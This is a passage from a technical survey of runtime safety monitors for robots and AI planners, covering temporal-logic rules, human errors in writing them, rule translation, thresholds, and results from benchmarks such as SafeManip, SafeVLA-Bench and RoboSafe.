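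These robustness values can show how an attempt failed. In one test, a ketchup bottle kept a drawer from closing. The values showed that the drawer had moved and then stopped at a fixed position, which helped the planner infer that it had to remove the bottle first. With up to three replanning attempts, the robot succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 without these values.

Torshizi and colleagues also created 49 simulated tasks with constraints on position, order or timing, and compared STeP with SmolVLA, a small VLA, and with a version of STeP that uses a cost function instead of STL:

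| System | Task completed | A constraint violated | Completed with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| STeP without STL | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |

The comparison with SmolVLA doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring, because STeP read object positions directly from the simulator and used a motion planner, while SmolVLA used camera images. STeP without STL is a fairer comparison, but STL affects planning and motion control as well as the monitor, so the improvement can't be credited to replanning alone.

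Replanning is also too slow to stop an arm about to touch a bowl, so it suits problems that leave time for a call to the planner. *RoboSafe*'s guardrail replans in a more limited way, by inserting only the missing action.

### When stopping is the wrong response

The easiest response to an alarm is to stop the robot. This works for the raw-meat rule, because a gripper that doesn't move can't contaminate another bowl. But if a burner is on, a stopped robot can't turn it off, so stopping would prevent one violation and cause another. A robot holding a pan of hot oil or helping someone out of a chair can't safely freeze or cut power to its motors either.

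Pranger and Könighofer mention doing nothing and braking as simple replacement actions for a shield. Either is acceptable only if it is safe in every state where the shield might use it. Doing nothing usually satisfies rules that only ban actions, but it can break a rule that requires a follow-up action.

A shield enforces such a rule mostly by restricting what the robot does earlier, so that enough time always remains for the follow-up. This requires an estimate of how long the follow-up takes. Suppose a burner must be off within 120 seconds of being lit, turning it off takes 10 seconds, and the garage is 40 seconds away. A trip to the garage and back, including turning off the burner, takes 90 seconds, so the shield can let the robot leave the kitchen up to 30 seconds after lighting the burner but must block the trip after that. A robot already in the garage must start back by the 70-second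 mark.

These times must be worst cases. If someone could close the garage door and trap the robot, then no state with the robot in the garage and the burner on belongs to the winning region, so the shield must keep the robot in the kitchen while the burner is on. If the robot might also drop the burner's knob or fail to grip it, and has no other way to turn the burner off, the shield can't let it light the burner. An automatic cut-off on the stove would solve this better than a smarter shield, because it works even when the robot has stopped.

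The controller that takes over must also be able to perform the follow-up. A VLA that has never learned to turn off a burner still can't do so when a monitor blocks every other action. Yüksel and Aksaray's method therefore needs a second policy that can satisfy the whole rule. STeP has explicit skills, but its controller plans only 1.6 seconds ahead, so a deadline has little effect on its movements until the deadline is close. Torshizi and colleagues acknowledge that the controller can wait if it is early but is less able to catch up if it is late.

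The problem is harder still without a deadline. Abate and colleagues restrict their method to safety properties because ensuring that something eventually happens is essentially the same problem as designing a controller for the whole task, which their method is meant to avoid.

Two required responses can also conflict. A robot with raw chicken on its gripper may have to turn off a burner whose knob people touch with clean hands. If washing takes 20 seconds, the shield has to include that in the time it reserves. If too little time is left, the robot has to break one of the rules, and the designer must decide in advance which one. In most kitchens, it is better to turn off the burner and clean the knob afterwards.

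## The work of writing rules and the mistakes made in it

A shield can weigh a lit burner against a clean knob only if someone has written a rule about each. A monitor also enforces a rule whether or not the rule is correct. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, cite software safety researcher Nancy Leveson's observation that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than coding errors.

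Writing a rule involves at least six jobs. For the burner rule, □(start → ◇[0,120] power < 50), they are:

| Job | For the burner | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name the hazard | A burner left on can start a fire | Nobody thinks of the oven |
| Choose the predicates | The burner comes on; it draws under 50 watts | A gas burner draws almost no electricity |
| Set the threshold | 120 seconds | A towel beside the burner catches fire sooner |
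| Write the formula | "Always, if the burner comes on, …" | The author leaves out "always" |
| Check what it allows | Look for harmful runs that satisfy it | The robot turns the burner off every 119 seconds and straight back on |
| Maintain it | Revise it when the tasks change | Someone raises the limit to an hour for a stew, and it stays there |

The run in the fifth row satisfies the rule because the burner goes off within 120 seconds each time it is switched on, yet the burner is on almost all day. Researchers have found that even experts do the fourth and fifth jobs poorly.

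### How often people write the wrong formula

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) started their study after a research talk on robot planning. The speaker, a roboticist, made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL), and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed. In a first round, 90 students wrote questions for one another, which showed where people disagreed. Three further rounds used the most revealing questions, about simple scenes such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants gave wrong answers at these rates:

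| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers who knew LTL | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, the raw-meat rule becomes raw → (¬clean W wash), which applies only to the first step of the run. If the robot starts with an empty gripper, the run satisfies this formula at once, and the monitor raises no alarm whatever the robot touches later.

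When describing formulas in English, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 confused "until" with "weak until." Others believed the first condition must turn false as soon as the second turns true.

Some wrong answers came from ambiguous English rather than faulty logic. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on now or later, or that it switches from off to on, and some participants chose the meaning the researchers hadn't intended. The students were also told to check only the syntax of their formulas, while an engineer can test a rule on recorded runs. But the test sentences were much simpler than most safety rules.

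*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, also covered finite runs. Two classes of students who were studying finite-trace LTL (LTLf) got 21% and 25% of their formulas wrong. The 24 respondents recruited through a research symposium on finite-trace logics got 34% wrong, although each answered only a couple of writing questions and some were short of time. Students new to temporal logic got 66% wrong after reading a textbook, and 63% wrong on a harder test after a lecture.

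In one task, people had to write a formula meaning "red is on exactly once". Fourteen wrote ◇(red ∧ ○□¬red), which requires red to be on at some moment and never again after that, but doesn't stop it from coming on earlier. A rule of this form meant to limit a robot to one dose of detergent would allow five, because no dose follows the fifth.

Other mistakes arise only because runs are finite. The formula □(red → ○(¬red ∧ ○red)), which seems to describe a blinking light, requires each red step to be followed by another red step two steps later, so no finite run that shows red can satisfy it. Seven answers missed this.

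A better interface may help people write rules. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested a search tool based on LTLf and found that people with no training in logic could form queries and understand the results. Some struggled with constraints, and in one question only the constraint separated the right answer from others with plausible start and end states. Rules about order also depend on what happens between the start and end, so constraints are the harder part of writing rules for a safety monitor too.

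Greenman and Prasad's group has also used its catalogue of mistakes to build the LTL Tutor, an interactive learning site. In *Eventually, Understanding*, a 2026 talk on this work, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues start by asking whether "x until y" requires x to become false when y becomes true, which it does not.

### Why a second reader may miss the mistake

The usual safeguard is to have someone else read the rule. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well that works with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. For each of 30 sets of STL constraints for a team playing capture the flag on a grid, participants judged whether every plan that met the constraints would win. They could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan can meet them" or "invalid because the team could lose".

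Participants scored 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications but wrong about those that allowed a loss. The latter correspond to safety rules that allow the harm they are meant to prevent.

People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but their scores varied widely. They were also very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. A manager therefore can't use an expert's confidence to decide which rules to recheck.

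Changing the format of the formulas didn't help much either. Siu and colleagues showed some as symbols, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. The researchers also found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

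The task was demanding because participants had to consider both safety and success, and most were new to the notation. Someone reviewing the raw-meat rule has a narrower question but must still consider every run the rule allows, and participants seem to have failed at this. Siu and colleagues suggest that many looked for one winning plan and did not check further.

Hurley and colleagues tried to correct this by making people produce examples. Participants in two groups had to draw three winning paths that met the specification before answering "valid", or a losing one before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a runtime monitor rejected any path that broke the specification. A control group answered without having to draw any paths.

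| Group | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, monitor checked them | 67% | 40 minutes |
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |

There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would give 50%. The differences in score were not significant, but each group had about 15 people after the researchers excluded those who gave up, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point improvement. Still, drawing paths clearly didn't make people reliable. Without feedback, 34% of the paths they drew broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate.

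Requiring winning paths may have drawn attention to the wrong cases. One participant did the opposite and imagined a robot that was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for such cases by generating varied runs whose robustness is close to zero. For a burner rule with a timer, the burner would go off after 119 seconds in one of those runs, and a reviewer might ask what happens if it comes straight back on.

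An existing tool, STL Debugger, helps the person writing a formula compare it with the intended meaning by generating example signals. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which used the tool to write rules for dangerous traffic situations, reports that it helped even authors with a background in logic. This report is based on their experience with their own formulas, not on a controlled test.

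### LabGuard and the translation of safety manuals

Many safety rules already exist in plain language, so a program that translates them could save much of the writing. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried this for laboratory robots in *LabGuard*. They collected 203 rules: 71 from safety manuals, 62 from the hazard statements in the chemical database PubChem, 50 from experts and 20 from chemical safety references. Paraphrases brought the total to 812 examples, and five annotators reviewed each one.

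LabGuard doesn't translate a rule into a temporal-logic formula. It fills in a form with six fields. For a warning against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, they are:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Predicate | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
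| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

Another program selects a ready-made check for that type of constraint and runs it whenever the robot proposes one of the listed actions. A separate record of what each container holds tracks the effects of earlier actions, so the rule doesn't have to. After the robot pours bleach into a beaker, the record lists bleach in that beaker, and the program can catch an attempt to add acid by checking only the next pour. This works in a simulator that always knows the contents, but in a real laboratory a person could add bleach without the record changing.

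Yang and colleagues trained their translator on three of the four sources and tested it on the fourth, rotating through all four. The best version scored an F1 of 79.4 out of 100 on identifying the actions a rule applies to, but it matched the predicate exactly in only 23.1% of cases. Some mismatches are harmless, since "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" mean the same thing. Only 80 of the 812 examples concern the order of steps, so these averages are weak evidence of how well the translator handles sequence rules.

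The abstract reports a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%, which could be mistaken for the effect of adding a monitor. The results table shows that both figures come from robots with a monitor, and that only the translator differs:

| Translator | F1 for actions | Exact predicate | Unsafe events | False interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small language model, untrained for the task | 62.4 | 11.4% | 39.5% | 11.3% |
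| Simple text patterns | 58.7 | 15.8% | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model, untrained for the task | 68.9 | 16.3% | 32.4% | 8.7% |
| LabGuard's best version | 79.4 | 23.1% | 23.8% | 6.2% |

The starting point of 39.5% is also weak, since simple text patterns did better. Still, the improvement over the patterns is about ten points, with fewer false interventions. Yang and colleagues explain that a monitor can work with an imperfect predicate as long as the translator identifies the right actions and substances, because the ready-made check supplies much of the rest.

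A second test, which replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scripted scenarios, separates translation errors from missing rules. Even with no safety layer, 7 of the unsafe scenarios were scored as caught. LabGuard's best version caught 41, and rules with perfect, human-checked fields caught 54. The other 16 needed kinds of checks that LabGuard doesn't have, such as tracking a reaction that gives off heat. A better translator could therefore have caught 13 of the 29 scenarios that the best version missed.

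Yang and colleagues also compared robots with and without the safety layer, on a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. Success rose from 10% to 40%, and violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. Much of this came from a filter that limits position, joint angles and speed, and needs no translated rules. On its own, the filter raised success to 30% and cut violations to 0.9. On ordinary tasks, the full system changed at most 0.5% of the robot's actions and didn't reduce success. All of these tests were in simulation.

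### Translating language into LTL and STL

Engineers have long looked for easier ways to enter temporal-logic rules. Tumova and colleagues mention LTLMoP, a 2010 tool that accepts a restricted form of English, and a graphical interface from 2013. Researchers have since turned to large language models, which accept ordinary sentences.

A translator has to get both the operators and the predicates right. In "wash up after handling meat", it has to recognise a trigger and a ban, and connect "meat" and "wash up" to predicates that the robot's software can evaluate. *GinSign* (2025) concentrates on the predicates, linking phrases to the symbols a particular system defines. LabGuard's low score for exact predicates suggests that they account for much of the difficulty.

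Other researchers try to limit how often the translation is wrong. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses conformal prediction to give translations into LTL a correctness guarantee, and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) combines selective conformal prediction with a check on meaning, for several logics including STL. Here, as with sensor errors, a conformal guarantee holds only for inputs like those used for calibration. A translator calibrated on commands like "go to the kitchen, then the hall" may do worse on a food-hygiene manual.

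A guarantee that a sentence was translated correctly into a formula does not cover what the sentence leaves out. A perfect translation of "Turn the burner off within two minutes" still permits the robot to turn the burner back on immediately. The same limit applies when a model selects the rules for a situation. RoboGuard's remaining failures came from rules that its model omitted or got wrong.

### Where the thresholds come from

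A correct formula can still contain the wrong limit. If the rule's writer watched the robot for a while and set the limit just above what it normally does, a robot that always bangs into a cupboard would look safe.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEVLA-BENCH*, therefore take their thresholds from outside the policies they test. Their benchmark scores simulated robots on eight kinds of STL rule, with limits that include:

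| Quantity | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | 200 newtons | ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people |
| Movement of an object the robot should leave alone | 5 millimetres | The difference between a touch and a push |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15 degrees | A cautious stand-in for spilling |
| Joint torque | 87 newton-metres | A cap on the arm's joints |

An outside source makes a limit easier to defend, but someone still has to decide whether it fits. The ISO specification sets its limit for contact with people, but the benchmark applies that limit to furniture. A 15-degree tilt is harmless for a half-full mug but far too much for a full bowl of soup. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they set limits for each kind of rule, not for each object or task.

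They also tested how much the choice of limits matters by multiplying the limits by factors between 0.5 and 2.5. The ranking of policies changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means an identical order. Halving the force limit had the largest effect, lowering the correlation for the safety rate to 0.55. Stable rankings are enough for choosing between two policies, but whether a monitor stops a particular robot depends on the limit itself. A 190-newton push raises no alarm if the limit is 200 newtons but stops the robot if it is 100.

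### Writing one rule for many objects and tasks

Huang and colleagues wrote the *SafeManip* rules about properties of objects, because a kitchen contains too many things for anyone to write rules about each one. Their catalogue, ManipVerse, covers 262 kinds of object and fixture. Each has about six properties on average, drawn from a set of 60 that includes "fragile", "raw" and "microwavable".

Every rule about a property applies to any new object that has it. If someone adds duck to the catalogue as uncooked meat, a commonsense rule marks it as raw, and the raw-meat rule applies to it without change. Rules about combinations work the same way, so one rule can forbid using any heater on any object that isn't cookable.

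Huang and colleagues took some properties from the simulator's data, derived others from commonsense rules, and had a language model propose the rest, which they then checked. People still have to choose which properties matter and correct the labels, and a single wrong label affects every rule that uses it. If the catalogue doesn't list raw eggs as a contamination hazard, the monitor will miss that hazard even if the formula is correct.

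Some rules should apply only to certain tasks. A robot carrying a cup should keep it level, but a robot sliding a bottle into a wine rack has to tilt it. Fan and colleagues handle this by giving each task one of seven templates, or two if it combines two kinds of movement, along with tags for relevant properties of its objects. Each of the eight rules lists the tags it needs and the tags that switch it off. This was enough for all 58 tasks they evaluated, without exceptions for individual tasks. A new task of a familiar kind needs only a template and perhaps a few tags.

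The tags apply to the whole run, so a rule switched off for one stage of a task is off for every stage. Suppose a robot has to carry a full glass to the table and then put a bottle in the rack. The tilt rule is off because of the second stage, so the robot can spill the glass in the first stage without breaking any active rule. Fan and colleagues accept this risk to avoid false violations. A monitor with memory could switch the rule off when the robot picks up the bottle and on again when it lets go, but someone would have to define those events.

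Tags also don't show whether a rule is reasonable for a task. On one drawer task, every successful run by every policy broke a rule. Either the task requires hard contact or the limit is too strict, and a person has to decide which.

### Learning rules from examples

Rules can also be learned from data. Tumova and colleagues describe methods that learn LTL formulas from demonstrations, and others that learn STL formulas or only their thresholds. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) surveys this kind of work for LTL. An engineer can read and edit a learned formula, unlike a neural network.

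Demonstrations are as ambiguous for a program that learns rules as for one that learns a policy. If everyone in the recordings washes their hands after handling chicken, the rule could be "wash before touching clean dishes", "wash before touching anything" or "wash within a minute". Only a recording of someone breaking one of these rules, labelled as acceptable or not, can distinguish between them, and few people will deliberately contaminate a bowl to make one.

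Thresholds have a similar problem. If the people in the recordings never tilted the cup more than 12 degrees, a program might learn a 12-degree limit, even though the drink might not spill until 25.

An alternative is to ask people to judge hypothetical runs. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents such a method, using the example of a robot that picks up and delivers items. The user first accepts a run with a pickup followed by a delivery, and rejects one where both happen in the same step. These answers fit the formula □(pickup → ◇○deliver), which requires a later delivery after every pickup. They also fit stricter formulas, so the program looks for a run that one candidate formula allows and another forbids. It finds one in which the robot makes two pickups and then a delivery. The first formula allows this run, but the user rejects it,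 so the program discards that formula.

This method asks people to do something they do well. In the finite-trace study by Greenman and colleagues, the three groups that already knew temporal logic got only 2 to 8% of the questions wrong when judging whether a given run satisfied a formula, and they made far more mistakes when writing formulas. Judging a run against one's own intention should be even easier, although the study didn't test that.

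The user's answers can only distinguish between rules that use predicates recorded in the example runs. If the runs record pickups and deliveries but not whether the gripper is clean, no number of questions will produce a rule about contamination. The user also has to recognize danger from a short list of events, and may accept "clean with bleach, then descale" without thinking of the chlorine gas this can release.

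### Can a limited set of rules cover an open world?

Critics of written rules object that a home contains more hazards than anyone can list. LabGuard's results support them. Even with perfect translations, its monitors missed 16 of 70 unsafe scenarios, and the researchers had chosen those scenarios themselves. The monitors could easily miss more in an unfamiliar laboratory. Fan and colleagues note that their eight kinds of rule don't cover people standing nearby, heat damage or actual spills.

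Defenders reply that many accidents are familiar. Food-safety and workplace regulators have recorded for decades what goes wrong in kitchens, and Huang and colleagues based ten templates on that record. Most of the unanticipated objects a household robot meets will be hot, sharp, fragile or dirty in ways that an existing rule covers. Reusing templates also means that fewer people have to write formulas, which was the hardest task in the human studies. Experts can test one template thoroughly, as Huang and colleagues did when they found that most of theirs needed changes before they worked on real traces.

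This reply is convincing for hazards that belong to one object or one well-known sequence, but weaker for harm that comes from unusual combinations of steps. ManipVerse's 60 properties form 3,540 ordered pairs and 205,320 ordered triples. Nearly all are harmless, and a template can express any dangerous one once someone has thought of it. But no catalogue of properties identifies the dangerous ones, and each object involved may look safe on its own.

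The two sides also disagree less than it seems about what to do. A missing rule leaves the robot no more dangerous than it was without a monitor, as long as nobody treats a lack of alarms as proof of safety. That condition is hard to meet, because an operator who has watched a robot work for months without an alarm may start leaving it alone with tasks the rules don't cover.

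## Tests of sequence monitoring on learned policies

A clean test of sequence monitoring would compare two monitors on the same robot runs, one with memory and one that judges each action alone. The difference between their results would show how much sequence-only harm memory catches. None of the headline results below comes from such a comparison. Most come from benchmarks that count violations of every kind of rule. What these results show about sequence monitoring depends on whether the rules require the robot's history, whether the monitor intervened or only recorded violations, and where it got its information.

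### Task success and safety

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies against their *SafeManip* rules. All seven attempted 40 tabletop tasks in LIBERO, and five also attempted 50 kitchen tasks in RoboCasa365, with 50 runs per task. The main score is the number of violations per *triggered event*, a moment when a rule starts to apply, such as the start of a grasp. A policy that makes ten grasps and loses its grip once scores 0.1 on the grasp rule. Dividing by triggers keeps a policy from looking more dangerous just because it gets more done.

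On LIBERO, the policies that completed more tasks broke fewer rules per trigger, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365 the correlation was +0.66, so the more successful policies tended to be less safe. That correlation comes from only five policies, and with a sample that small it would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. This result is weak evidence that capability makes robots more dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect better policies to be safer on harder tasks.

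The LIBERO result may also depend on the choice of rules. OpenVLA had the worst collision record in *SafeManip*. But when Fan and colleagues scored LIBERO runs with *SafeVLA-Bench*, OpenVLA stayed within every limit about as often as π0.5 (77.4% of runs versus 77.6%), although OpenVLA completed 27 percentage points fewer tasks.

*SafeVLA-Bench* covers more policies, 18 on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa365. Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90% of their runs, yet 18 to 28% of their runs were unsafe. On RoboCasa365, 38 to 56% of successful runs broke at least one limit, depending on the policy. Among five RoboCasa365 policies tested from the same starting conditions, success rates ranged from 43 to 82%, but only 49 to 52% of each policy's runs were safe.

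Violations are more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Across both simulators, Fan and colleagues found a violation in 58% of failed runs and 22% of successful ones. In *SafeManip*, failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per trigger as successful ones.

A policy can also avoid violations by doing nothing. Peng and colleagues ran three VLAs on *ManiGuard* without training them on its tasks. Between 78 and 83% of the runs had no violation, but at most 1.8% completed the task, and in most of the runs without a violation the robot never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore also report the violation rate among *engaged* runs, in which the robot touched a relevant object. Training π0.5 on the benchmark's demonstrations raised its engagement from 41 to 84% of runs and cut the violation rate among engaged runs from 54 to 21%. Its overall violation rate fell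 only from 22.3 to 17.5%, because the robot engaged more often and so had more opportunities to break a rule.

### How SafeVLA-Bench scores severity

A yes-or-no verdict treats a 201-newton push and a 500-newton blow alike. Fan and colleagues distinguish them with a *Violation Severity Index*. Each measured quantity has a limit and a second value that counts as severe, which for the main limits is twice as high. If a rule has robustness ρ, the depth of its violation is

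d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / Δ)

where Δ is the distance from the limit to the severe value. The contact limit is 200 newtons and the severe value is 400, so Δ is 200:

| Peak force | Robustness ρ | Depth d |
|---|---|---|
| 190 N | 10 | 0 |
| 201 N | −1 | 0.005 |
| 300 N | −100 | 0.5 |
| 500 N | −300 | 1 |

A run's score is the depth of its worst violation, and the index is the average over all runs, including safe ones. A robot arm's collision with itself always scores 1, because the rule against it has no natural scale.

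On RoboCasa365, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of the nine policies, 12.3% of all its runs, partly because it rarely succeeded. A ranking by unsafe successes alone would have put it first, even though it had the highest severity index, 0.318.

Dividing by Δ makes values in newtons and degrees comparable, though Fan and colleagues caution that equal depths aren't necessarily equally harmful. Like ordinary robustness, the index uses only the worst moment, so it can't measure harm that accumulates.

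### How much the headline rates depend on history

*SafeVLA-Bench* provides little evidence about harm that arises only from a sequence of actions, because all its rules are invariants that set limits at each moment. A guard could check contact force, tilt, joint torque and self-collision without any record of earlier actions. The rule closest to depending on history is the five-millimetre limit on how far a bystander object has moved, which several small nudges might together reach.

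Many of its violations are also very short. In runs that broke a force limit, the longest spell above the limit typically lasted one control step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa365, or at most 200 milliseconds. The force showed little gradual build-up beforehand, so a monitor would have little warning. *SafeManip* ignores contacts that brief, so the same contact can count as a violation in one benchmark but not in the other.

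*SafeManip* has rules that need memory, but they contribute little to its overall violation rates. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of training one policy, GR00T N1.5, and found that collisions and unsafe starts to an action accounted for 88% of all triggers. Apart from short filters against sensor noise, the rules for both depend only on the current state. Across the three versions, task success rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per trigger stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. But the rates for less common rules changed in opposite directions, falling from 0.044 to 0.025 per trigger for unstable grasps and rising from 0.038 to 0.082 for failures to get food or liquid into the right container.

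RoboCasa365's tasks themselves cause violations of the contamination rule, which should otherwise be the best test of sequence-only harm. The tasks place raw food in contact with boards, plates and counters, and the benchmark has no washing action, so even a policy that copies the demonstrations perfectly breaks the rule. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the measured rate of 1.15 to 1.96 violations per trigger as a property of the benchmark. The rate can exceed one because the ban resumes after each violation. It doesn't show whether a learned policy would wash its gripper if it could.

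This also complicates the most suggestive result in the study. From the shortest kitchen tasks to the longest, violations per trigger rose from about 0.03 to 0.075, and the share of runs with any violation rose from 12 to 60%. Longer tasks have more triggers, which can explain the higher share of runs with violations but not the higher rate per trigger, so policies might become less reliable as sequences get longer. However, the pooled rate appears to include contamination, which is more likely in long food-handling tasks. If only three triggers in a hundred were contamination triggers with 1.5 violations each, they would add about 0.045 to the rate, which is the whole increase. Longer tasks also involve different objects and movements. LIBERO has no long tasks, so it can't be used to separate these explanations.

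Successful runs of the plating and serving tasks had about 0.10 violations per trigger, compared with 0.06 for all runs of those tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that the robots reached the goal through unsafe contact. Scripted contamination could produce the same pattern, because a robot that finishes a plating task must handle both the food and the plate.

One of the seven policies, RLDX-1, has its own memory. On RoboCasa365 it had the largest share of runs that were both safe and successful. It also had the highest share of safe runs in *SafeVLA-Bench*, at 53.1%, but those rules hardly need memory, so something else about the policy may explain its lead.

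### Tests built around the order of actions

Peng and colleagues built ordering requirements into *ManiGuard*. In 26 Jar tasks, the robot must close a jar before lifting it, and in 30 Lid tasks it must cover a container before moving it. The training data contained 40 demonstrations of each task, and the monitor had approved every one, so a policy trained on them had no examples of lifting an open jar.

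For the Jar tasks, Peng and colleagues trained three versions of each policy. The instruction left out the safety rule, stated it in words or gave it as an LTLf formula. The table shows the share of engaged runs without a violation:

| Policy | Rule left out | Rule in words | Rule as a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 61% | 74% | 69% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 51% | 64% | 57% |
| SmolVLA | 30% | 42% | 33% |

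Stating the rule in words helped every policy by 11 to 13 points, but 26 to 58% of engaged runs still broke a rule. This is some of the best evidence that learned policies fail to pick up a required order from correct examples, though each figure comes from at most 78 runs and counts a violation of any rule in the task's specification. In another set of tasks, taking apart stacks of dishes and boxes, neither format helped consistently.

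A monitor may not need memory to catch these violations. If a camera shows that the jar is open as the robot starts to lift it, a guard can block the lift without knowing what came before. The Jar tasks test whether policies act in the right order, but not whether detecting the mistake requires a sequence monitor.

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robots that plan with language models, also includes ordering rules, such as turning a stove off at some point after turning it on. Its other rules are invariants. It leaves out rules with deadlines because current household simulators don't model time accurately enough.

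*SENTINEL* tests whether a model can translate a safety rule into temporal logic, whether its plan satisfies the correct formula, and whether its actions in the simulator do too. For the last test, Zhan and colleagues sample several runs from the same starting point and merge them into a tree that branches where the runs diverge. They use *computation tree logic*, which can require a rule to hold on every branch. A single unsafe run then breaks the rule, so the safety rates should be lower than rates for individual runs.

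| Model | Safe plans | Safe in execution | Successful and safe in execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

The model with the safest plans was the least safe of these three in execution. But the two stages used different sets of tasks, so the drop doesn't measure how much danger execution adds. The overall rates also combine ordering constraints with invariants, and some hazards that appear only in execution are purely spatial, such as a lit candle close to paper.

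### Hazards left behind after the task

A missed follow-up action, such as failing to turn off a burner, is easier to isolate than actions done in the wrong order. IS-Bench, a simulated household benchmark by Lu and colleagues, contains 161 ordinary tasks with 388 hidden risks. It scores hazards the robot must deal with before a risky action separately from those it must deal with afterwards.

Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, used it to test a planner with a memory for *persistent obligations*, unsafe conditions that the robot must resolve before the task ends. The planner's memory is a graph of objects and their states, such as a tap that is running or a cloth next to a heater. After each action, a vision-language model updates only the part of the graph near the objects involved. Rules over the graph identify hazards,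 and a matching piece of advice goes into the planner's prompt. The table shows the percentage of hazards that each model dealt with:

| Model | Before risky action, alone | With memory | Follow-up, alone | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.2% | 46.8% | 46.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 16.7% | 61.5% | 76.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 70.9% | 72.0% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | Not tested | 71.7% | Not tested |
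| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | Not tested | 61.3% | Not tested |

Without help, all five models handled follow-ups much better than precautions but still left roughly a quarter to a half of the follow-up hazards unresolved.

Sima and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately with Qwen3-VL-8B. When the model rebuilt the whole graph from the latest image at every step, the follow-up score dropped from 89.4% to 72.3%, partly because a running tap vanished from the graph once it was out of view. Giving the planner the graph as memory, without the advice, raised its score only from 46.2% to 57.5%.

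This comparison comes closest to the test with two guards, because both versions had the same advice and differed mainly in whether they kept earlier facts. The memory mostly tracks the current state of things the camera can't see. A sensor on the tap would provide the same information, but no sensor in an ordinary kitchen can detect past contact with raw chicken. The follow-up score also has no deadline, so a robot can leave a burner on for most of the task and still pass if it turns the burner off before finishing.

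With only basic advice in memory, task success on the 90 test episodes fell from 63.3% to 60.0% because some reminders came too early. The planner, for example, turned off a tap before it had filled the cup. After 60 practice episodes, during which the system rewrote its own advice, task success reached 64.4% and the follow-up score reached 80.5%.

Hazards left at the end of a plan, such as an appliance still on, are common even when the planner has perfect information. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) gave language models written descriptions of a home and asked for complete plans for 243 tasks, with an average of 12 potential hazards each. With safety guidelines, examples and a chance to revise its plan, Gemini 3 Pro produced safe plans for 85% of the tasks. Leftover hazards accounted for 62% of its unsafe tasks.

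Farag and colleagues contrast these results with a test on single actions, in which Qwen3-32B recognised 91.8% of unsafe actions. The same model produced safe plans for only 51% of tasks. This gap may simply reflect the number of chances to fail in each plan, rather than a special weakness with sequences. A model that handles each of 12 independent hazards correctly 91.8% of the time would get through all of them in 36% of tasks. Qwen3-32B's 51% is higher than that, although not every potential hazard arises in every plan.

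### When the guard intervenes

*RoboSafe* is the clearest test of a guardrail that reads an agent's action history and acts on it. Wang and colleagues attached the guardrail to three agents built on GPT-4o in a simulated home. At the start of a task, the guardrail's own model infers prerequisites, obligations and adjacency rules from the instruction. The guardrail then checks the agent's recent actions against them.

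Wang and colleagues tested hazards of context and hazards of time separately, and compared *RoboSafe* with other guardrails, including the model-based ThinkSafe and the rule-based AgentSpec. These are averages over the three agents:

| Measure | No guardrail | ThinkSafe | AgentSpec | RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextually dangerous tasks carried out | 84.1% | 7.6% | 66.2% | 4.8% |
| Long tasks with a temporally safe plan | 10.0% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 36.7% |
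| Long tasks with a safe plan carried out | 8.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 32.0% |
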